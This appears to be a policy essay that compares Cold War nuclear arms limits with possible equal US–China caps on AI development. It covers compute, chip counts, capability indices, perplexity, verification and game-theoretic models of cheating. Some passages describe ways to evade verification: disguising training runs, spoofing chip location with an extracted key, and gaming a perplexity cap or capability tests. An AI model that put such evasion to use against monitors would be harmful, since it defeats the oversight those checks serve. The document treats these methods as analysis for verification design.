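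If the United States, Russia and China each had an equal ceiling of 1,550 warheads, each would face 3,100 belonging to the other two. An American president who regarded Russia and China as partners against the United States might find that unacceptable, but a higher American limit would give the other two the same complaint Jackson had made.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a discouraging precedent for unequal ceilings. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 the government gave notice that it would leave the treaty. An unequal agreement with China would probably have to be temporary or offer China something in return, such as limits on American missile defences.

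Daryl Kimball proposes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) that China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START. Like the Interim Agreement of 1972, the freeze would stop growth without first settling how large a force each country deserves. It would constrain China most, because China is still expanding its force.

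New START expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits while the two countries negotiated, but President Donald Trump declined. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that would include China. Soon after the treaty lapsed, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither country would do anything drastic for six months. That period produced no new agreement. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* [How the American "better" became the enemy of the good], 2026) that the two governments were not holding talks and that Moscow saw no point in offering further initiatives.

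The title is a fair criticism of the American decision, though Putin's offer would have kept the numerical limits without restoring inspections. A treaty with Russia alone would have left China free to expand its arsenal, but without one the United States and Russia are free to expand theirs too.

Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits. Xi's own statement left out the usual demand that the larger powers cut first, which may be a sign of flexibility. But Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether the United States will give up 2,000 weapons. That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700, nearly three times the 2025 estimate for China. In December, according to Kimball,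 the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China.

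## What would an equal cap on AI development count?

American and Soviet negotiators could bargain over numbers because they had agreed on what to count, first launchers and later warheads. Governments that wanted an equal cap on AI development would first have to choose a unit. They could limit the computation that goes into each model, the number of AI chips in each country, or what the finished models can do.

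Developers build a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model until it is good at predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, they give it tasks such as solving a science problem or writing a program, and reinforce whatever led to success. Both stages can use thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model also takes computation, and many models give better answers if they spend longer reasoning first.

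### Computation per model

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each one performs per second, times the number of seconds the training takes.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a uniform limit in this unit. The institute wants governments to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller ones.

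The draft's thresholds would be the same in every country, but they would limit the size of each training run, not the number of runs. SALT limited how many launchers a country could have, so the draft is closer to a rule on missile size than to SALT's ceiling of 2,400. A country with ten times as many chips could train ten times as many models just below the threshold.

The draft's limit is low enough to forbid anyone to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 again, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24, though people could go on using existing models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Scher and colleagues chose a cautious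 limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

A low limit is also harder to verify. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and training might achieve half of that. If the limit were 10^24 operations, a data centre with 10,000 H100s would reach it in about 56 hours, or 0.6 percent of a year. To rule out one forbidden run in a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the centre's chip-hours. If the limit were 10^26, the run would take about 230 days, and inspectors would need to account for only about 37 percent.

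*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this accounting might work. A data centre would keep a record of everything its chips did, and a verifier would repeat some of the recorded jobs to see whether the results matched. The two governments would need a computing centre that each trusted not to leak its secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors could also try to recognise training from a chip's power use, but a government determined to cheat could probably disguise it.

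Scher and Thiergart found a limit on data connections more promising. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. The slow connection could carry text to and from users, but not the far larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. This would require physical access but only minor changes to existing technology. Another option was a tamper-resistant processor beside each chip to monitor its activity. Engineers could probably design and test one in less than two years. But most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research.

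Even a perfectly verified limit on training would leave out the computation a model uses after training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that better AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before answering.

### Chips

An equal limit on each country's chips would most closely resemble SALT's equal aggregates. It would cover training, research experiments and the running of finished models. Because newer chips are faster, the governments would need a counting rule, such as converting every chip into its equivalent in H100s.

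The draft agreement would have governments locate their existing chips, track new ones from the factory and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. It would not give each country an equal total. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, but only two weeks to reach 10^22. The rule would therefore help enforce the ban on large runs much more than the approval requirement for medium-sized ones. Twenty hidden clusters of 16 could reach 10^24 in about ten weeks if combined without losing speed.

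An outsider could check chips more easily than training. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. Future chips could report their location, which a verifier would confirm by timing their replies to servers around the world. The location check would fail if someone extracted a chip's secret key and used it to reply from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips, while a government could spread a training run across many small sites.

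But a chip count does not show how the chips are used. One country might use most of them to serve customers and another to develop its next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its computation, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee the AI agents doing that research. Those figures would be better evidence of the pace of development than a chip total, but outsiders would need access to the company to check them.

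### Capability

Capping what models can do would address the danger more directly. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. The method, which the research group explains in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is:

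score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here s measures how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Very easy and very hard tests do little to distinguish models, because every model scores near 100 percent or near zero, so the method combines results from about 40 tests to compare about 200 models.

A scale like this ranks models more reliably than it measures the distance between them. A cap only needs the ranking, since a model is either above the line or below it. The more serious problem for a treaty is that developers can train a model to do well on particular tests or, under a cap, to do badly on them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research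 are getting harder to measure.

Outside testers would also need to know that they had the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests inside a protected part of the chip that runs only code both governments have approved, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand attack by a well-resourced state. Developers can also test a model only after training at least part of it, and by then a country that has exceeded the limit already has the forbidden model.

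Companies already find this kind of access uncomfortable. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research in October 2026, on condition that the company could redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A rival government would ask for the same evidence, and Anthropic would have more reason to refuse.

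### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure that lies between training compute and test scores. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, argued for comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If p1, p2 and so on up to pN are the probabilities that a model gave to the N words that actually came next, then:

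log-perplexity = −(log p1 + log p2 + … + log pN) / N

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

Pachocki wanted developers to commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November two of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, appealed more broadly for laboratories to agree on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Both proposals would set equal caps for companies, though governments could adopt the same unit.

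overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's figures for log-perplexity: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the number fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

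Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and a cap on it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI models:

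| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, although the two models had almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar figures, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

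In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 reasoning models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. At a fixed perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best models of this kind. On those numbers, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov did not know whether the result would hold for the leading companies' models, or if developers put all their effort into whatever the cap did not restrict.

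The numbers are also hard to compare between developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measured their models on their own code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily make a shared set of texts, but they worry more about cheating. A model that never used the letter Z would give zero probability to every word containing it. Its perplexity would then be infinite, so it would pass any cap, even though it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell subtler ones from ordinary changes in training.

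Larsen and colleagues also expect developers to keep finding better training methods that the cap stops them from using. A company that broke the limit, or a rival that stole the methods, could then apply them all at once. Arms controllers would call this breakout. Larsen and colleagues still support a cap on perplexity, because even a temporary delay would be useful and developers could improve the standard later.

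Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, which Pachocki had not proposed. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and Kaplan offered to work with him on shared measures. They do disagree about whether a cap on pretraining would make AI safer if developers responded with more reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues give Kaplan some support, since they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

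### Why equal compute is not equal capability

Training compute is easier to define than perplexity, but its relation to capability keeps changing. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that each year developers need only about a sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same level of capability. According to IT之家, McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP since June 2026.

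Suppose that countries A and B both obey a limit of 10^24 operations, but A's methods are seven months ahead. With a sixfold gain each year, A's lead is worth:

6^(7/12) ≈ 2.8

Country B would need 2.8 × 10^24 operations to match A's best model, which exceeds the cap. This example is an illustration, not an estimate of the gap between the United States and China. The measured gap between their models reflects hardware as well as methods, so a seven-month gap in results would probably mean a shorter one in methods. The answer also depends on how fast efficiency improves. The lead would be worth 1.9 times the compute if efficiency improved threefold a year, and 3.8 times if it improved tenfold.

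To give both countries equally capable models, a treaty would have to allow B more compute than A. That would be the kind of agreement with offsetting asymmetries that Kissinger preferred and Jackson opposed.

Scher and colleagues recognise that better algorithms would make models at their threshold more capable, so their draft also restricts research, with interviews and whistleblowers to help detect violations. If the restrictions worked, A's lead would stop growing, but B could not legally do the research it needed to catch up. The American proposal of May 1973 to freeze MIRVs had a similar flaw, since it would have kept the Soviet Union at zero MIRVs.

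Efficient training also weakens the case for watching only large clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued that Anthropic's low figures were bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. Another user replied that Anthropic had spoken of "most" of its models, so the strongest could have used more compute. That is a fair correction, but if Epoch AI's trend continues, the same problem will arise later.

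### Chips and launchers

Chips, like missile launchers, are expensive objects that inspectors can count, but the count leaves out much of what matters. A chip counts the same whether its owner has the best training methods or poor ones, much as a silo counted as one launcher whatever missile it held.

Chips are much easier to hide than missile silos, though. Satellites could photograph a silo, but 16 H100s fit into two servers. Improvements are also harder to see. The United States could watch Soviet flight tests of MIRVs, but a better training algorithm needs no test that a foreign government could observe. A company can use the algorithm on all its chips as soon as it has written the software.

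A single violation could also matter more under an AI cap than under a cap on launchers. One extra silo would hardly have affected a balance of more than 2,000 launchers on each side, whereas a country that completed one forbidden training run could copy the resulting model onto every chip it owned. Chips also have civilian uses, which launchers did not, so an equal limit on chips would restrict ordinary business along with AI development. The burden would be greatest for the country that used AI most.

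SALT II partly made up for the limitations of counting launchers by also limiting the warheads on each missile. Governments could similarly lower the compute threshold as methods improved. If methods improved sixfold each year, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^23 after one year to hold capability steady. It would reach 10^22 in less than three years, and 16 chips could complete a training run of that size in two weeks.

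## Would equal caps make AI restraint acceptable to rival states?

Supporters of an equal cap on AI development can borrow their argument from SALT. It has three premises:

1. Neither the American nor the Chinese government would have to sign itself into second place.
2. A legislature could defend the deal in one sentence, because both countries would have the same limit.
3. The weaker country would gain recognition as an equal.

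This argument fit the facts in 1974, because the United States and the Soviet Union had similar numbers of delivery vehicles. The United States and China are much further apart in computing power.

### How far apart the two countries are

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate uses customs records and includes chips China makes itself. The ratio is about seven to one, compared with 1.1 to one for delivery vehicles in 1974.

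The gap is wider when chips are counted by owner than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70 percent. Google alone had about a quarter, the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling could explain much of the difference between 5 and 10 percent. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the number could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million.

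China cannot easily close the gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

The gap in model capability is smaller, and its size depends on the measure. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind and never less than four. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might be as long as nine months. On another index in early December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models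 (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). A Chinese negotiator could cite the 2.7 percent to argue that the two countries are already equals, and an American could answer with the ratio of seven to one.

### Where the ceiling falls

Suppose the United States currently has 72 units of computing power and China has 10, and they agree to an equal ceiling on each country's total.

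| Equal ceiling | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | Stops growing | Can grow sevenfold |
| 50 | Cuts 22 (31 percent) | Can grow fivefold |
| 10 | Cuts 62 (86 percent) | Stops growing |
| 8 | Cuts 64 (89 percent) | Cuts 2 (20 percent) |

Any ceiling between 10 and 72 would require cuts only from the United States. A ceiling below 10 would require cuts from both, but the United States would have to give up 62 more units than China. The Vladivostok ceiling also lay between the two forces, but the Soviet Union had to remove only about 100 delivery vehicles out of 2,500.

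China's right to grow might also be worth little. New capacity is doubling every nine months worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If China's total grew at that rate, it would take 21 months to go from 10 units to 50. With Huawei's low output and American export controls, it would probably take much longer. Kissinger would have called this theoretical equivalence. China could reasonably ask the United States to relax its export controls as part of the deal, since they would otherwise prevent it from using its right to grow.

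These numbers weaken the argument for American voters in particular. In the 1970s, the United States wanted equality because it was behind in launchers. It is now ahead in computing power, so an equal ceiling would require it to give up a large lead. Parity would not put the United States behind, but an opponent could still call it a surrender. A senator could easily defend a ceiling by saying that both countries have the same limit, but an opponent could reply just as briefly that America has to cut while China can keep growing, which would be true of most possible ceilings. Jackson opposed SALT II even though its equal totals met the wording of his own amendment.

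The premise about rank is stronger for China. Its leaders would have trouble signing a treaty that permanently allowed them one-seventh of the American total, a much worse ratio than the one Japanese officers resented in the 1920s.

### What the two governments have said

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that their countries had a relationship of "strategic stability" based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The White House had used similar words in the title of a September fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

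Washington and Moscow once both used the phrase "equality and equal security" without agreeing on a number. "Reciprocity" is at least as vague. It could mean that both countries accept the same limit or that both make the same cut. These two meanings are incompatible when the United States has 72 units and China has 10. Equal limits require the United States to give up 62 more units than China, while equal cuts leave it 62 units ahead.

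The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In its account of the September talks, China said the two sides could work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan 2026, *'Always under human control'*).

In Shenzhen, the US and Chinese leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military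 AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work. A rule about military decisions also does not limit how much AI a country develops.

Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This is what one would expect, since most limits would constrain the country that is ahead more than the one behind. BigGo Finance reported that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China shortly before Trump and Xi met. The dispute over those controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The United States is unlikely to sign a treaty that gives China the right to catch up while it restricts chip sales to keep China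 behind.

### Five ways to write a cap

An equal ceiling on total computing power is only one way to apply equality. The table compares it with four others in the same units.

| Design | Example: US / China | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceilings | 50 / 50 | Both have the same right | Only the United States has to cut |
| Equal end point, unequal cuts | 8 / 8 by an agreed date | Both cut and both end up equal | The United States gives up 64 units and China 2 |
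| Freeze at present ratios | 72 / 10 | Nobody has to cut | China formally accepts a lower rank |
| Unequal caps with compensation | 60 / 15, plus benefits for China | Each side gets something it wants | The benefits are hard to value and easy to withdraw |
| Identical rules without totals | The same limit on every training run | No ranking, and nobody gives up chips | The United States can do seven times as many runs |

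**An equal end point** worked in the INF Treaty, and it would suit China's traditional view that the larger nuclear powers should cut first. But American businesses use AI chips every day and could not give them up as easily as the American and Soviet governments gave up one class of missile. A limit of zero is more plausible for a particular activity, such as training runs above an agreed size.

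**A freeze** is the quickest to negotiate, because the governments would not have to decide what each deserves. The Interim Agreement of 1972 left the United States with 27 percent fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union, and Congress accepted this for five years. A freeze on computing power would leave China with 86 percent less than the United States. Chinese leaders might tolerate that briefly if it stopped an American project they feared, but the longer it lasted, the more it would look like a permanent ranking of China below the United States.

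**Compensation** could be access to American models, chips for civilian use or a share of the profits from AI. Scher and Thiergart describe an extreme version in one of three hypothetical futures at the end of their report. An American company, working with the US government, builds an AI system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China fears that the system will quickly design much more capable successors. China threatens war, and to avoid it the two countries agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. The monitoring applies mostly to the United States, because China has few chips. China might also receive the previous generation of models or some of the economic gains.

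Scher and Thiergart call this story plausible but not likely. They set it in early 2026, and it did not happen, although the chip share in it was close to the real one. In the story, the United States accepts restraint only because the alternative is a possible nuclear war. Slowing down, admitting inspectors and perhaps also paying China would be very hard to defend in the Senate in calmer times. Their report also mentions an alternative that American sceptics would prefer. If export controls on chips and strong security around finished models preserved the American lead, the US government could slow AI development through its own laws, at least for a while, without an agreement with anyone.

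**Identical rules without totals** avoid most of the arguments about rank. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, for example, sets one limit on the size of any training run. It would stop the largest American runs without promising China equality in chips, and American companies could keep using their data centres to serve customers. This is probably the easiest of the five designs for both governments to sign, though China would have to accept that the United States could still run far more experiments and copies of its finished models.

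### How long would an agreement last?

Even a cap that both governments were willing to sign would fail if either could gain by cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. If only the leader stops, those ideas gradually run out, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

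When both stop, each can try to advance in secret. In Gan's main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If a country catches its rival in time, it resumes development and both get 1.0. Let m be the average number of detections a month and w the number of months a cheater needs to succeed. Cheating goes undetected for that long with probability e^(−mw), so it does not pay if:

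3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5, which means mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

Monitoring that makes m detections a month reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Mutual compliance is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, detections a month. The agreement therefore works only if cheating takes at least 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months.

A secret programme started at the beginning of the pause would take the follower 12 months, which gives the leader enough time. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a programme that starts later runs faster. It would take only 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 if it started after two, even though the visible gap between the countries had not changed. The time falls below 6.9 months in month 19, and after that neither government would pay for enough monitoring. The agreement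 could last until about month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if it cost twice as much. Gan compares this with the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause.

The agreement is shorter, or impossible, when the two countries are more alike:

| Rivals | Months a cheater needs at the start | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, relying mostly on the leader's ideas | 12.0 | 18.9 |
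| Six months behind, with more research of its own | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, with equal computing power | 4.4 | Never |
| Equals, where a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| Equals, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |

Equal ceilings on computing power might make a treaty easier to sign, but they would also create a serious problem, because each country would have less time to respond to cheating by the other as China approached the American total.

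The actual figures may already be less favourable to an agreement than Gan's main example, in which the follower's research matches only what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its computing power. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. If both countries devote the same share of their chips to research, a country with 10 units of computing power to the leader's 72 would have √(10/72) ≈ 0.37 of the leader's research speed. That is between two of Gan's other cases, 0.27, where the agreement lasts 8 months, and 0.42, where it lasts 2.5 months.

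These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control, and takes the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from another group's scenario. The model also assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. Epoch AI's figure for new chips is nine months, and slower growth would make the agreement last longer. The general result is more convincing than the dates, because a country with more chips can catch up faster whatever the exact numbers are.

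Deterrence in this model is also quite weak. When monitoring is just sufficient to deter cheating, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Countries comply because cheating has no higher expected payoff, but a government that saw a rival's success as a disaster would want the chance of it to be much lower.

The same model gives some support to equal caps. The window shrinks mainly because both countries keep adding chips, which is an argument for limiting total chips as well as training runs. Freezing those totals would remove the main cause, although better algorithms could still speed up a secret programme. The model also favours an equal division of the benefits over one that gives the leader more. In the main example, each country expects half of the strategic control that AI brings, and the agreement lasts 18.9 months. If the leader expected 55 percent, the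 follower would have less reason to comply and the agreement would fail after 10.8 months. If the follower expected 55 percent, it would last 25.7 months. A larger share of the benefits for China could therefore make an agreement last longer, although a larger share of the chips could shorten it.

The leader could also benefit from a cap that restrained only itself. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe from AI is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and to 27 percent if both do. By the end of those 12 months, however, the follower has caught up, so a longer pause has to include both countries. A leader who thought the danger was much smaller would have little reason to accept even a 12-month pause.

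### How would the cap end?

A government is more likely to accept a limit if it knows how the limit can change. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap training compute. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. The treaties dealt mainly with countries that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

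Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the governments could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the cap for two more years or end it. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised to study the problem before deciding on limits. AI changes faster, so Finke would impose the limit first and settle the conditions for relaxing it later.

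A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke is thinking of an outside country that buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so the members would have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead.

This plan could give China recognition without an equal number of chips, because China would have the same say as the United States over when to raise the cap. Finke also mentions a variation that would require only some members to agree, but China would lose much of that benefit if it were not one of them.

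Lifting an equal cap would not affect both countries equally. If the treaty had limited only training runs, the United States would leave it with several times as many chips as China and could use a higher limit at once. China would then have a reason to keep the cap, and American companies would have a reason to press for its removal. Finke warns that companies would work to satisfy the conditions whatever their purpose, and that developers who expected a cap to expire could prepare for that day.

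Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty held for more than a decade, but it is a poor model for a lasting unequal cap because Japan, which had the lower limit, was the country that gave notice.

### What was easier in SALT

Most AI chips belong to companies, whereas missile launchers belonged to governments. Five American firms have more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and rent much of it to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A treaty would have to divide the American allowance among competing businesses, each of which could lobby against its share.

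An agreement on equal caps would also have to specify which country's total each chip counts toward. If 72 percent of computing power is in the United States and 10 percent in China, about 18 percent is somewhere else, almost twice China's share. Chinese companies rent some computing power abroad, and American companies could build data centres in allied countries. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents from an American one could count toward the Chinese total, the American total or neither. SALT's negotiators could leave allied missiles and forward-based aircraft out of the count because neither omission threatened either country's ability to retaliate.

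That ability allowed Kissinger to dismiss 200 extra Soviet launchers, but AI has no established equivalent. Nobody knows what level of AI would make a country safe regardless of what its rival had. China's nuclear weapons still deter an attack, and Scher and Thiergart's story depends on China using the threat of war to slow the United States down. But a nuclear threat is a dangerous way to enforce a limit on software, and the United States might not believe it.

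The value of a lead in AI is also uncertain. Sceptics of equal caps fear that a country whose AI can do its own research could gain a lead so quickly that its rival would never catch up. In Gan's scenario, going from automated programming to AI that is better than top human experts takes 18 months, and the second half of that path takes only three. If such a lead is decisive, a small undetected violation could outweigh years of compliance. But leads in AI have been short so far. Epoch AI finds that the best models that anyone can download have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. If that continues, a small violation would matter less and an equal cap would be easier to accept. However, the downloadable models have advanced while the leading developers were selling access to their systems and publishing some of their methods, which a secret programme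 would not do.

Negotiators would also have less time. The United States and the Soviet Union took 55 months to turn the Vladivostok figures into a treaty, and their forces hardly changed in size during that period. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow almost 70-fold in 55 months. A ceiling based on today's totals would be far below what both rival states had by the time they signed it, unless they froze their totals while they negotiated.
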